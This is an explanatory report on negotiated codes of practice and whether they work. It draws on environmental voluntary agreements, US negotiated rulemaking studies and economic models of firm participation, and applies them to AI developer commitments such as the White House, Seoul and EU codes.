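# When negotiated codes of practice for AI developers hold

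## What a negotiated code is and what it means for one to hold

A negotiated code of practice is a set of written rules that companies draft with public officials and other interested groups, and that a company joins by signing. European governments made hundreds of similar agreements with polluting industries in the 1980s and 1990s. Advertising and online platforms also have codes, and governments have used them for artificial intelligence since 2023. Much of what AI developers have promised about safety is now in codes and public commitments that they helped to write. The value of those promises depends on whether the parties can agree on a text, whether the companies that sign it do what it requires, and whether the harm it targets then goes down.

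### Between a company's own rules and the law

Negotiated codes fall in the middle of a range that runs from rules a company writes for itself to rules a legislature writes for everybody. Who writes the rules changes along that range, and so does who has the power to act on a breach.

| | Who drafts | Who signs | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own rules | The company | The company alone | The company, unless it invites an auditor | Customers, investors and staff, by leaving |
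| An industry association's code | The association | Its members | The members, or auditors acting for the association | The association, mainly by expulsion |
| A negotiated code | Companies, officials and outside groups | Companies that choose to join | A company, an auditor or a public authority, depending on the code | Anyone from nobody to a regulator with a law behind it |
| Law | Legislators and agencies | Nobody; it binds every company in its scope | Public inspectors | Regulators and courts |

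The entries for negotiated codes are the vaguest in the table because the codes themselves vary. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), described two national styles. In Germany, an industry answered for its target as a whole. If it missed the target, the government would legislate for every firm, including those that had done their share. This encouraged free riding, because a firm could benefit from the avoided regulation while leaving the cost to its competitors. In the Netherlands, each firm signed its own contract, which could make it liable in a civil court, and local authorities wrote the targets into its operating licence. In one count, about 90% of the Dutch agreements were legally binding, compared with 2% of the German ones.

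The EU's codes for AI are closer to law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on artificial intelligence, already places duties on developers, and a code offers one recognised way to meet them. A developer that declines to sign still has those duties and must show by other means that it meets them. Börkey and Lévêque describe a similar Danish scheme for greenhouse gases in the 1990s. Energy-intensive firms could pay the carbon tax in full, or commit to a list of energy-saving investments and pay less. A firm that broke its commitments had to pay back the tax it had avoided. The Danish tax office was what later sections call a legal backstop, a public authority that can act when a code's own procedures fail.

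The "other interested groups" in the definition matter too, because when industry and regulators bargain alone, the regulator may gradually adopt the industry's view of what is reasonable, a problem known as capture. Barth, Brau and colleagues, in *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, treat this as the central weakness of negotiated agreements and see no easy remedy. Open procedures and outside participants guard against weak targets, but they take time and money and remove some of the flexibility that made a voluntary approach attractive.

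### Agreement, compliance and effect

Some schemes fail even to reach agreement, either because negotiations collapse or because nobody adopts the finished text. In the 1990s, for example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, set criteria for an environmental label on detergents, but manufacturers opposed the criteria and no detergent carried the label.

Compliance means that signatories do what the text of the code requires. An outsider could check this by comparing their conduct with the text, but the information needed is often missing. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, by the political scientist Harrison, cites a 1997 Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring.

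The effect of a code is the change in harm it causes, compared with what would have happened without it. High compliance does not guarantee any effect. Suppose users trick six companies' chatbots into writing convincing fraud letters about 1,000 times a month. The companies sign a code that requires each of them to test its product for this fault before release and publish the result. An auditor confirms that all six do so. But the code does not require them to fix the faults they find, and the count stays at 1,000 a month, so the code has no effect despite full compliance.

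Real codes have come close to this. In 1995 German industry pledged to use less energy per unit of output. Critics whom Börkey and Lévêque cite calculated that the pledge implied an improvement of 1.2% a year between 1987 and 2005, so industry could have met it while improving more slowly than the 1.8% a year it had averaged from 1970 to 1993 with no pledge. Over eighteen years, the lower rate cuts energy use per unit by about a fifth and the higher one by more than a quarter.

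For this reason Börkey and Lévêque judge the ambition of a target separately from its implementation. They trace ambition mostly to politics. The Dutch chemical industry accepted comparatively demanding targets because it expected the government to impose the same ones by regulation if talks failed. The German government, however, cared more at the time about sparing its companies extra costs. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a later book of case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes is "often questionable".

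### Why measuring an effect takes a comparison group

Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to a code. Germany's agreement to phase out CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, beat its targets. But substitutes were available at the same price and consumers were pressing for the change, so the agreement may have added little.

Harrison separates three comparisons that evaluators can make. The simplest is with a past year. A better one is with "business as usual", an estimate of what companies would have done in the same period without the code. The most demanding is with the realistic alternative. If companies signed the code to prevent regulation, that alternative is the regulation. She notes a double standard in which critics tend to measure regulation against perfect compliance, while supporters of voluntary programmes count any improvement on today as a success. A code might beat business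 as usual and still be a bad bargain if a workable law was available.

Companies that did not sign are an imperfect guide to business as usual, because companies decide for themselves whether to join and the two groups may have differed from the start. The resulting error, called selection bias, can overstate or understate a code's effect. If the firms that join are those that find the rules easiest to follow, perhaps because they follow them already, a simple comparison overstates the effect. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety and environment programme, and suggests that some wanted the cover that membership gave them. Members of such a programme could look worse than outsiders even if the programme had improved their performance.

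Two statistical methods deal with parts of this problem, and both recur in the studies of chemical plants discussed later. One of them, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that companies that signed a code went from 1,000 cases of misuse a month to 700, while those that didn't sign went from 600 to 500. The signatories still have more cases, so comparing levels makes the code look useless. But looking only at the signatories' fall of 300 overstates the code's effect, because cases also fell by 100 at the other companies. The method subtracts the second fall from the first, which gives an estimated effect of 200 fewer cases a month. This assumes that the signatories would also have improved by 100 if they hadn't signed. If they signed because they were already preparing a fix, the assumption is false and the estimate is too high.

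An instrumental variable deals more directly with the fact that companies choose whether to join. It is something that makes some companies more likely to join the code and affects the harm only through their joining. The clearest example would be a lottery. If the drafters of a code invited companies at random, invited companies might be 40 percentage points more likely to sign and have 8 fewer cases of misuse each, on average, than companies that weren't invited. Since the invitations could affect misuse only through signing, the average effect on companies that signed because of their invitation would be 8 divided by 0.4, or 20 fewer cases each. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes*, a review of public health methods, gives the same condition, that the instrument may affect the outcome only by encouraging or discouraging exposure to the policy.

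Instruments are rarely as random as a lottery. A chemical company with twenty plants makes one decision for all of them about joining an industry programme, and the features of nineteen plants may influence that decision without affecting the twentieth plant's emissions. That is plausible, but data alone cannot prove it, and a reader who doubts the instrument has reason to doubt the result. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) applied two sets of instruments to Responsible Care, using records from 3,278 plants over fourteen years. The amount of data matters because instruments usually give imprecise estimates in small samples.

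### The codes and commitments that AI developers have signed

This report relies mainly on four documents. The first two are pledges to governments, with few procedures for carrying them out. The other two, from the EU, are negotiated codes in the full sense.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the **White House commitments** in July 2023, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC. Eight more companies followed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The promises included testing systems before release, partly through independent experts, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*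 (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". No regulator was responsible for enforcing them, although researchers have since scored the companies on them.

**The Seoul commitments (2024).** Sixteen companies agreed to these commitments at a summit in May 2024, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The framework must set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and in the extreme case the company must not develop or deploy the model. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so a company with lenient thresholds can comply as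 fully as one with strict thresholds. A company can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

**The EU code for general-purpose AI (2025).** General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies and other groups, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider of such models. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises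 these providers, monitors whether signatories keep to the code.

**The EU code on marking AI-generated content (2026).** The Commission published this code on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the underlying duties took effect (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It covers the machine-readable marks that developers put into generated images, sound, video and text, and the labels that publishers put on deepfakes and some AI-written text. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). Meta was one of them, so its refusal a year earlier was not an objection to codes in general.

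### What older codes can and cannot teach

These documents are young, and evidence about their effects is thin, but older industries have decades of experience with codes. The chemical industry has the best data, because US plants report their toxic emissions to a public inventory every year and because the industry's Responsible Care programme ran for years on self-reporting before it brought in outside auditors. After the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, investors marked down other chemical companies too, as Lenox recounts. One firm's accident had damaged the reputation of all, which gave each a reason to care how the others behaved, and AI developers may recognise that position. Advertising codes are useful because they deal in judgements, such as whether an advertisement is aimed at children, so much depends on the wording and on who hears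 complaints. Online platforms are the most similar to AI developers, and in several cases are the same companies. For platforms, the EU began with voluntary codes and later tied them to law.

AI differs from all of these in ways that both help and hinder codes. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, which should make agreement easier and makes free riders easy to spot. Research summarised by Barth and colleagues found that voluntary initiatives generally work better in concentrated industries. But having so few companies also makes it harder to measure a code's effects. Researchers can't repeat the chemical studies, which covered thousands of plants, with ten developers, especially when nearly all of them have signed.

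The technology also changes faster than the rules. The AI Office plans to review the marking code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and has set the same interval for the general-purpose code. Developers replace their leading models several times in that span, so a test that was demanding when it was written may be trivial or irrelevant by the next review.

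How well evaluators can measure a code's effect also depends on the kind of harm it targets. They can count unlabelled deepfakes and could eventually tell whether the marking code reduced them. The safety chapter and the Seoul commitments target events that may be very rare and very severe. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and that a code halves it, which would be a large success. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% with the code and 82% without it, so ten such years would be almost no evidence that the code had worked. Evaluators will have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether companies ran the tests they promised and acted on the results. Harrison warned environmental researchers against assuming that intermediate achievements lead to less pollution, but those researchers could check by measuring the pollution, whereas evaluators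 of these codes have no comparable way to measure catastrophic risk.

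## Reaching agreement in negotiated rulemaking

A code has no effect until its drafters agree on a text. Negotiated rulemaking is a US procedure in which a federal agency and the groups a planned rule would affect try to write the rule together. The resulting regulation binds a whole industry, while a negotiated code binds only the companies that sign it, but the participants are much the same. These negotiations are also unusually well documented, with studies of how long the talks took, who went to court afterwards and whether the participants thought the effort worthwhile.

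US agencies normally write a draft rule themselves, publish it for comment and issue a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. By the late 1970s critics thought this encouraged everyone involved to act like litigants. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, trace the alternative, negotiated rulemaking, to Schuck's own 1979 essay, which suggested that agencies preside over bargaining between the affected parties. In 1982 Philip Harter, a specialist in administrative law, turned the idea into a detailed scheme for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration tried it the next year for a rule on flight crews' working hours, and Congress removed doubts about its legality with the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

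### From an agency's notice to a proposed rule

Under the Act, the head of an agency decides whether a topic suits negotiation. The agency may use a convener, a neutral person who identifies the groups that the rule would affect and advises whether talks are feasible. The agency then publishes a notice that lists those groups and proposes a representative for each. Anyone who feels left out has 30 days to comment or apply for a seat on the negotiating committee. The committee normally has at most 25 members, at least one of whom represents the agency, and meets in public. A facilitator, whom the committee must approve, can chair the meetings.

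The members seek consensus, meaning unanimous agreement unless they all first agree to accept something less. Even a unanimous text binds nobody, as the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) points out. The agency may alter or abandon it, and members may oppose a rule they helped to write, though they sometimes promise not to. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) negotiated emission limits for wood stoves in 1986, the other parties agreed not to sue if the final rule matched the committee's draft.

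If the agency accepts the text, it publishes it as a proposed rule and takes public comment, as with any other proposal. The White House budget office reviews the draft, members of Congress may press for changes, and opponents can still challenge the rule in court, where the Act gives it no special protection. The committee therefore reaches consensus early in the process, and many people who had no part in it can undo it later. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997), the main statistical study of the procedure, compares keeping such a consensus intact to building a house of cards.

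### Conditions that help a deal

Harter wanted agencies to decide whether to negotiate a rule by looking for conditions that made success more likely. Congress wrote several of these conditions into the Act.

One of Harter's conditions for successful negotiation was a limited number of affected parties. He thought that negotiation would fail if a rule covered all of industry but affected each sector so differently that even several people could not represent them all. The size of a committee matters especially when its members must agree unanimously. Suppose that each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft. A committee of eight would then agree about two times in three, and a committee of 25 only a little more than one time in four. Real members influence one another, and negotiators can win over a holdout with a concession, but each extra member is another person who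 may need one. The makers of the most advanced AI models are few enough to negotiate together, but it is much harder to say who should represent the people their models affect.

The Act also calls for a balanced committee whose members will negotiate in good faith. Balance can make the talks harder because it brings in people who disagree. But a group with no representative on the committee has made no concessions and has no reason to defend the result, so leaving it out may only postpone the dispute.

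A deadline matters because some parties benefit from delay. A company that would have to buy new equipment under a rule can put off the expense for as long as talks continue. Harter thought negotiations worked best when a decision was imminent or inevitable, because stalling then achieves little. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act requires the agency to consider whether the committee is likely to reach consensus within a fixed period.

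The agency must also be willing to use the result "to the maximum extent possible" within its legal obligations. Participants have little reason to give up something valuable for a text that the agency may ignore. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement* (2017) adds that officials should announce at the start which options are illegal or unacceptable to them, so that committee members avoid making concessions to secure them.

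Finally, Harter advised against negotiating over fundamental values. Parties can compromise on how often a factory must check its valves for leaks, or trade more frequent checks for a later starting date. Compromise is harder if one party believes that any exposure to a chemical is wrong. The EPA seems to have taken the advice. It mostly negotiated what one of its reports called "second-tier" rules, about how to run a programme whose purpose is already settled.

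### What each side expects if the talks fail

These conditions describe the committee and its task. Whether members settle also depends on what they expect to happen if they don't, as some of Coglianese's cases illustrate.

In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over thirty days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut, averaged over three hours. After publishing its proposal, the EPA brought the groups and the plant's owners together outside the formal procedure. Two months later they agreed on a 90% cut, averaged over a full year. The groups got the deeper cut they wanted, and the owners got more freedom in how to achieve it, because a yearly average lets a plant make up for bad weeks with good ones. Neither side liked the EPA's proposal, and both could see it was the likely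 outcome if they failed to agree.

Negotiation is less attractive to a party that expects to do better elsewhere. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings and abandoned 13 of them before reaching consensus. The EPA dropped one on nitrogen oxides, reportedly because President George H. W. Bush's administration became involved. A company that expects a friendlier hearing at the White House has little reason to make concessions to a negotiating committee. The EPA decided against negotiating another rule, on fuel additives, because too few of the key parties supported it.

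Sometimes a party gets a better deal elsewhere after the committee has agreed. The EPA negotiated its rule on cleaner-burning gasoline with oil companies, car makers, environmental groups and the renewable fuel industry. It later issued a separate rule, which Bush had told it to propose, requiring that 30% of certain fuel additives come from renewable sources. The second rule favored ethanol producers, and the oil industry felt betrayed. An oil industry association got a court to strike it down. Even when a committee includes all the right interests, its agreement can fail if one of its members, or a politician sympathetic to that member, can reopen it.

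An agency can still issue a rule after a party walks out of the negotiations. One party left the EPA's talks on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, and the committee never reached full consensus. The EPA wrote the rule itself, but the process took almost seven years from the first announcement, longer than for any other negotiated rule in Coglianese's data. A negotiated code is more vulnerable because, if the talks fail, there may be no official with the power to finish the text.

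### Did negotiation save time or prevent lawsuits?

Supporters told Congress that negotiated rules would be quicker to write and less likely to end up in court. Coglianese tested both claims. He identified every negotiated rulemaking federal agencies had announced since 1983 and found that 35 had led to final rules. The average time from the notice of intent to negotiate to the final rule was 835 days, and the median was 651.

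To find out whether that was quick, he compared it with ordinary rules, concentrating on the EPA, which had completed 12 negotiated rules, more than any other agency. He took rulemaking times from a 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong of the EPA's more substantial rules, and searched court records himself for lawsuits.

| | EPA's negotiated rules | Ordinary EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
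| Median time | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major statutes |
| Share of major rules challenged | 75% (3 of 4) | 57%, under the same two statutes |

The studies in the first two rows started the clock at different points, which may be why negotiation looks about three months faster. Kerwin and Furlong counted from the start of work on a rule, as recorded in internal files, while Coglianese counted from the published notice, which comes after a good deal of preparation. For four negotiated rules that appear in both studies, his method gave an average 131 days shorter than theirs. Adding 131 days to his average for all 12 rules brings it to 1,144 days, slightly longer than the average for ordinary rules.

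This result depends heavily on the farmworker rule. Without it, the average falls to 876 days, and negotiation is still about 100 days faster after the 131-day correction. But excluding the rule would unfairly favor negotiation, because an agency can't know when it starts talks whether they will break down. Any saving was probably small, and the data can't establish that there was one. A 1999 study that the Congressional Research Service cites also found no discernible effect, though it measured the time between the proposed rule and the final one.

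The finding on lawsuits surprised people more, partly because they overestimated how often ordinary rules were challenged. Officials, scholars and members of Congress had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency, and EPA staff told him that it wasn't based on any systematic analysis. The true rate from 1987 to 1991 was about 26%. A government review had credited negotiation with reducing the rate from 80% to 20%, but it had missed some of the suits and used the false 80% figure as its baseline.

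### Who sued, and whether those suits should count

Some of those who sued had taken part in the negotiations. A trade association for the asbestos industry signed the committee's limited statement of consensus on asbestos in schools, then challenged the rule without success. The American Water Works Association took part in talks on drinking water, but objected to a testing procedure that it said the EPA had added only in the final version. It withdrew its suit after further discussions.

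Other challengers had been absent from the negotiations. The committee on wood furniture coatings brought together furniture makers, their suppliers and environmental groups. The environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the committee agreed to list a number of these as "of potential concern". Furniture makers could easily accept this because they weren't using them. The burden fell on chemical companies whose associations weren't on the committee, and three of those associations sued. Irrigation districts brought a similar challenge to the Grand Canyon agreement because they bought electricity from the plant and expected to pay more for it, but they lost. In both cases the parties found it easier to agree because somebody else would bear part of the burden, which is a reason to be wary of treating consensus as a sign of a good rule.

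Harter rejected Coglianese's findings as "fundamentally flawed". He argued that measuring from published notices made the negotiations look longer than they were, and gave examples in which an agency had published an ordinary proposal before it turned to negotiation. Coglianese replied that he had started the clock only when an agency announced that it would negotiate. Harter also objected that a rule on leaks from chemical equipment took so long because Congress changed the law and the EPA folded the committee's text into a much larger regulation. Coglianese accepted that the change in the law had caused delay, but noted that such changes delay ordinary rules too. When he recalculated as if the EPA had finished the rule on the day it published the last notice of a committee meeting, the EPA's three major negotiated air-pollution rules still averaged 763 days, compared with 648 for the major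 air rules in the earlier study.

The argument about lawsuits is harder to settle, because it depends on what counts as a failure of negotiation. In 1996 Harter told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency had issued "intact", which would exclude cases where the agency departed from the deal. Coglianese answered that outsiders had challenged rules that the negotiators found acceptable. Harter later again criticized how Coglianese had measured time and litigation, and argued that negotiation had in any case produced better rules. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that none of this undercut his results and that Harter had no credible evidence that the rules were better.

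Some lawsuits matter less than others, since many groups sue to protect their position before a deadline passes and then settle. But counting only the more serious disputes still doesn't support the claim that negotiation prevents them. Judges decided two of the six challenges to negotiated rules, so 17% of the 12 negotiated rules led to a ruling. For ordinary rules, judges decided 29% of the challenges filed in the main appeals court from 1979 to 1990, which suggests that roughly 10% of significant ones led to a ruling.

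Twelve rules are also too few to support Coglianese's conclusion that negotiation probably led to more suits than there would otherwise have been. If negotiated rules faced the same 35% risk of challenge as ordinary significant rules, chance alone would still produce six or more challenges about one time in five. If negotiation had halved the risk to 17.5%, that many would occur only about one time in a hundred. This calculation treats the rules as independent and assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike. They may not have been, but agencies were supposed to choose the rules on which agreement looked most likely, which should have made challenges to the negotiated rules less likely. Negotiation did not bring the large drop in litigation that its supporters had promised, but whether it increased litigation is still open.

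### What the participants thought

Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, argue that some measures of an agreement matter more than lawsuits and delays. Their article reports on interviews that Kerwin and Langbein conducted with people who had taken part in making EPA rules. According to Coglianese, who saw an early draft of the comparison, the first phase covered 101 people from eight negotiated rulemakings, and the second about 50 people from six conventional ones.

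Participants in negotiations said they had learned more, rated the resulting rules more highly and were more satisfied overall than participants in ordinary rulemaking. Two-thirds thought they had substantially affected the outcome. Freeman and Langbein call this a legitimacy benefit, meaning that the rule was more acceptable to the people who helped develop it. The benefit remained after the researchers allowed for differences in the type of rule, the participants' affiliations and how much they thought they had gained. Participants did not think powerful groups had more influence in negotiations than in ordinary rulemaking. In both procedures, they named the EPA and big business as the most influential parties.

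The survey reached few people from failed talks, which tends to make negotiation look good. Seven of the eight negotiations had ended successfully, only six of the 101 people came from the one that failed, and the researchers had dropped the troubled farmworker talks because they had difficulty finding participants. In the early draft, 85% of negotiators said that the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

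People who have spent months on something may also persuade themselves that it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein answer that this would explain participants' higher satisfaction without making it less valuable, and that participants were willing to criticise the process, since 95% named something they disliked. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is acceptance among participants, but it is little evidence of acceptance by anyone else. Even among participants, 35% said that at least one affected interest had no representative.

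Acceptance among participants matters for negotiated codes because a company that dislikes the text can refuse to sign. Early supporters of negotiated rulemaking also expected companies to be more likely to obey rules they had helped to write. Such compliance would matter even more for codes, but neither interviews about satisfaction nor counts of lawsuits can test whether it occurs.

### Why agencies rarely use the procedure

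Negotiated rulemaking was never common. From 1983 to 1996 it produced 35 of roughly 47,600 final rules, less than 0.1 percent, even though President Clinton had ordered agencies to look for opportunities to use it. ACUS, which had originally promoted the idea, reports that by the early 2000s agencies were using it less than people had expected, and that its use recovered modestly in the years before 2017.

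One likely reason is the time and money that negotiation takes. Negotiators spent about six times as much professional staff time as participants in ordinary rulemaking, according to early results that Coglianese cites. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, spent 30 full days on the wood stove talks and estimated that written comments would have taken him three. Industry groups spent nearly $700,000 per negotiation on average, including research, while challenging a major EPA rule in court typically cost them between $150,000 and $250,000. A well-funded company can afford both, but Freeman and Langbein found that the burden fell hardest on smaller groups, and that environmental organisations had more trouble than big companies in deciding whether to take part. A procedure that takes this much time and money may therefore lose the participants it needs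 to be balanced.

ACUS puts more emphasis on the alternatives. An agency can hold workshops and listening sessions or publish an early request for information, and learn most of what it wants to know without seeking unanimity. Formal negotiation also falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires agencies to charter each committee and report on it. ACUS has asked Congress to exempt negotiating committees from those requirements. ACUS also mentions concerns that the choice of representatives can give some members too much power.

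Schuck and Kochevar still recommend negotiated rulemaking where an agency can easily identify the right parties, where those parties are likely to make concessions and build rapport, and where ordinary rulemaking has become very slow. This role is narrower than the one Congress had in mind in 1990, but fairly close to what Harter first proposed.

In some fields Congress requires agencies to negotiate their rules. Since 1998 the Department of Education has had to negotiate its rules on federal student aid, unless it finds that doing so would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress had already required negotiation for several of the department's earlier programmes. The department's six completed negotiations up to 1996 took 415 days on average, less than half as long as the EPA's. But the department told ACUS that negotiation had saved it no significant time,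 so its rules were probably quicker to write even without negotiation.

Compulsory talks did not prevent disputes either. Trade schools and companies that service student loans sued the department over several of these rules, and the loan companies accused it of breaking promises made during the negotiations. A statute that requires a department to convene a committee can't force the members to agree. If they don't, the department can still write the rule, as the EPA did for farmworkers. Members therefore have much more reason to settle if they fear what the department would write alone than if they like its plans or expect to defeat them in court.

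### Agreement through vague wording

When parties cannot agree on a point, they can sometimes finish the text by leaving that point vague or omitting it. ACUS notes that some committees seek consensus on a list of terms covering the major issues instead of drafting a rule. This is often sensible, since a committee of 25 is likely to draft technical regulations poorly. But it also lets members approve the same list while expecting different rules.

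Several of the disputes that Coglianese describes began because the parties understood an agreement differently. The gasoline committee's agreement didn't mention nitrogen oxide limits for the second phase of the programme. When the EPA imposed such limits, the American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, complained that the agreement ruled them out. The EPA rejected the complaint because it took the silence to mean that it was free to act. In the drinking water talks, the Natural Resources Defense Council believed that the water suppliers had accepted strict limits on certain contaminants. The suppliers said that their support for the limits depended on the EPA first having adequate data on microbes.

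Some gaps are oversights rather than deliberate compromises. In the talks on leaks from chemical equipment, industry representatives overlooked the rules for compressors. An EPA official later told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight at the time. The companies raised the matter only when they sued, and the EPA then changed the rule. If someone had pointed out the problem earlier, the final text would have been better, but the committee would have had one more issue to disagree on.

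In rulemaking, an agency eventually has to turn the agreement into legal text, and a court can decide what the text means. The parties to a code may have no agency or court to do this. Suppose a code tells AI developers to test their models for "serious" risks before release. Companies with very different ideas of what is serious could all sign it. But to audit a company, someone would have to decide what "serious" means, which is the question the drafters had avoided in order to reach agreement. A code that named the tests, the passing scores and the date for publishing results would probably attract fewer signatures, but an auditor could check whether a company had kept to it.

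## Why firms sign and why some hold back

Signing a code is usually voluntary, and it costs a company money because the company may have to run tests, buy equipment or change its products. Economists who study agreements with polluters explain signing mainly by what companies expect to happen if they refuse.

### Weighing a code against a possible law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) gives the standard version of this explanation. A regulator offers a polluter an agreement, and if the polluter refuses, the legislature may impose a law. The polluter signs if the agreement costs it less than the probability of the law times the cost of the law.

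Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 0.5 probability of passing. Refusing to sign then costs the company 50 on average, so it accepts a code that costs 30. If the probability falls to 0.2, refusing costs only 20 on average, and the company rejects the same code. An election or a change of minister could reverse its decision.

The regulator also has a reason to settle, since the legislature may pass no law. Suppose that the law would cut pollution by 100 tonnes, and that each extra tonne is harder to remove than the last, so that a cut of 50 tonnes costs the company 25 and a cut of 100 tonnes costs 100. If the law has a 0.5 probability of passing, the expected cut is 50 tonnes and the company's expected cost is 50. The company would therefore agree to cut up to 71 tonnes, which also costs 50. Any figure between 50 and 71 tonnes is better for both sides than waiting for the legislature,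 and the one they choose depends on who bargains harder. At a probability of 0.2, the range is only 20 to 45 tonnes. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) also finds that, with a single company, some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, but a weaker threat generally produces a less ambitious one.

Companies can also act before anyone threatens them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a case in which consumers must spend money and effort to get a law passed, and companies can make that effort not worthwhile by improving voluntarily. Suppose a law would be worth 35 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 20, leaving them 15 better off. If companies volunteer improvements worth 16, the law would add only 19, so consumers don't campaign. They end up 16 better off instead of 15, and the companies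 avoid the law by delivering less than half of its benefit.

Maxwell and his co-authors also found that US companies reduced their toxic releases when membership of conservation groups rose. The researchers took rising membership as a sign of a growing threat of regulation. The finding supports the theory only weakly, because conservationists can also sue companies or boycott their products.

### Keeping a code after signing it

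Once a company has signed, it keeps the code only if doing so costs no more than the penalty for a breach multiplied by the chance of detection. If keeping the code costs 30 and a breach has a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 300. If the chance of detection is 60%, a penalty of 50 is enough. Good checking can therefore make up for light penalties, which are often all a code has.

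Weak enforcement also makes signing more attractive. At a probability of 0.2, the company in the first example would refuse a code that cost it 30. But suppose a breach has a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 100. The company would then expect to lose 10 by signing the code and breaking it, and 20 by refusing, so its best choice is to sign with no intention of complying. A long list of signatories may therefore mean companies don't expect anyone to check.

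Many codes have no penalty of their own, and the main sanction for a breach is a renewed threat of a law. Suppose officials have a 60% chance of discovering a breach and respond with a law in 80% of such cases, and the law costs the company 100. The expected penalty is 48, so the company complies with a code that costs 30 to follow. But laws take time, and if this one would arrive five years later and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the expected penalty is worth slightly less than 30 today, so the company breaks the code.

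*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models this sanction and adds lobbying. Suppose that a cut of 100 tonnes by the polluter in the earlier example would be best for society, but that legislators care as much about campaign contributions as about public welfare. By Glachant's equations, the polluter's lobbying reduces the cut required by law to 50 tonnes. The polluter then spends 25 on pollution control and 25 on contributions. To avoid this total cost of 50, it would accept a binding agreement to cut up to 71 tonnes, so the agreement can be stricter than the law it replaces.

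If the agreement is not binding, the polluter weighs the cost of keeping it against the later cost of legislation and lobbying. A polluter that counts future costs at 80% of their value will keep an agreement to cut up to 63 tonnes. One that counts them at half their value will cut only 50 tonnes, which is no better than the law. A polluter that is less patient than that will cut even less, and may sign simply to delay legislation.

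*Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) concluded that such agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. The 2004 draft had found that they could also do better when lobbying was weak, if the polluter was patient. The result evidently depends on the details of the model, but in both versions a strong lobby strengthens the case for an agreement by making legislation a poor alternative, but also makes the agreement harder to enforce by making legislation a poor punishment for breaking it.

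### When four signatures are enough

When there are several companies, each can hope that the others will sign. Suppose there are five identical companies, a code costs each signatory 30, and a law costs each company 100. If at least four companies sign, there will be no law. Otherwise, the law is as likely as before. Four companies have signed, and each of the five now considers changing its mind.

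| Average cost to the company | Law has probability 0.5 | Law has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four stays | 30 | 30 |
| One of the four leaves | 50 | 20 |
| The fifth stays out | 0 | 0 |
| The fifth joins | 30 | 30 |

At 0.5, each of the four stays because the code would fail without it. The fifth company has no reason to join, so it free rides on the others. At 0.2, each of the four would rather leave, and the code collapses. Even at 0.5, the code may not get started, because a company that signs alone pays 30 and still faces the law. Somebody has to persuade four companies to sign together, and an industry association or a negotiating committee can do that.

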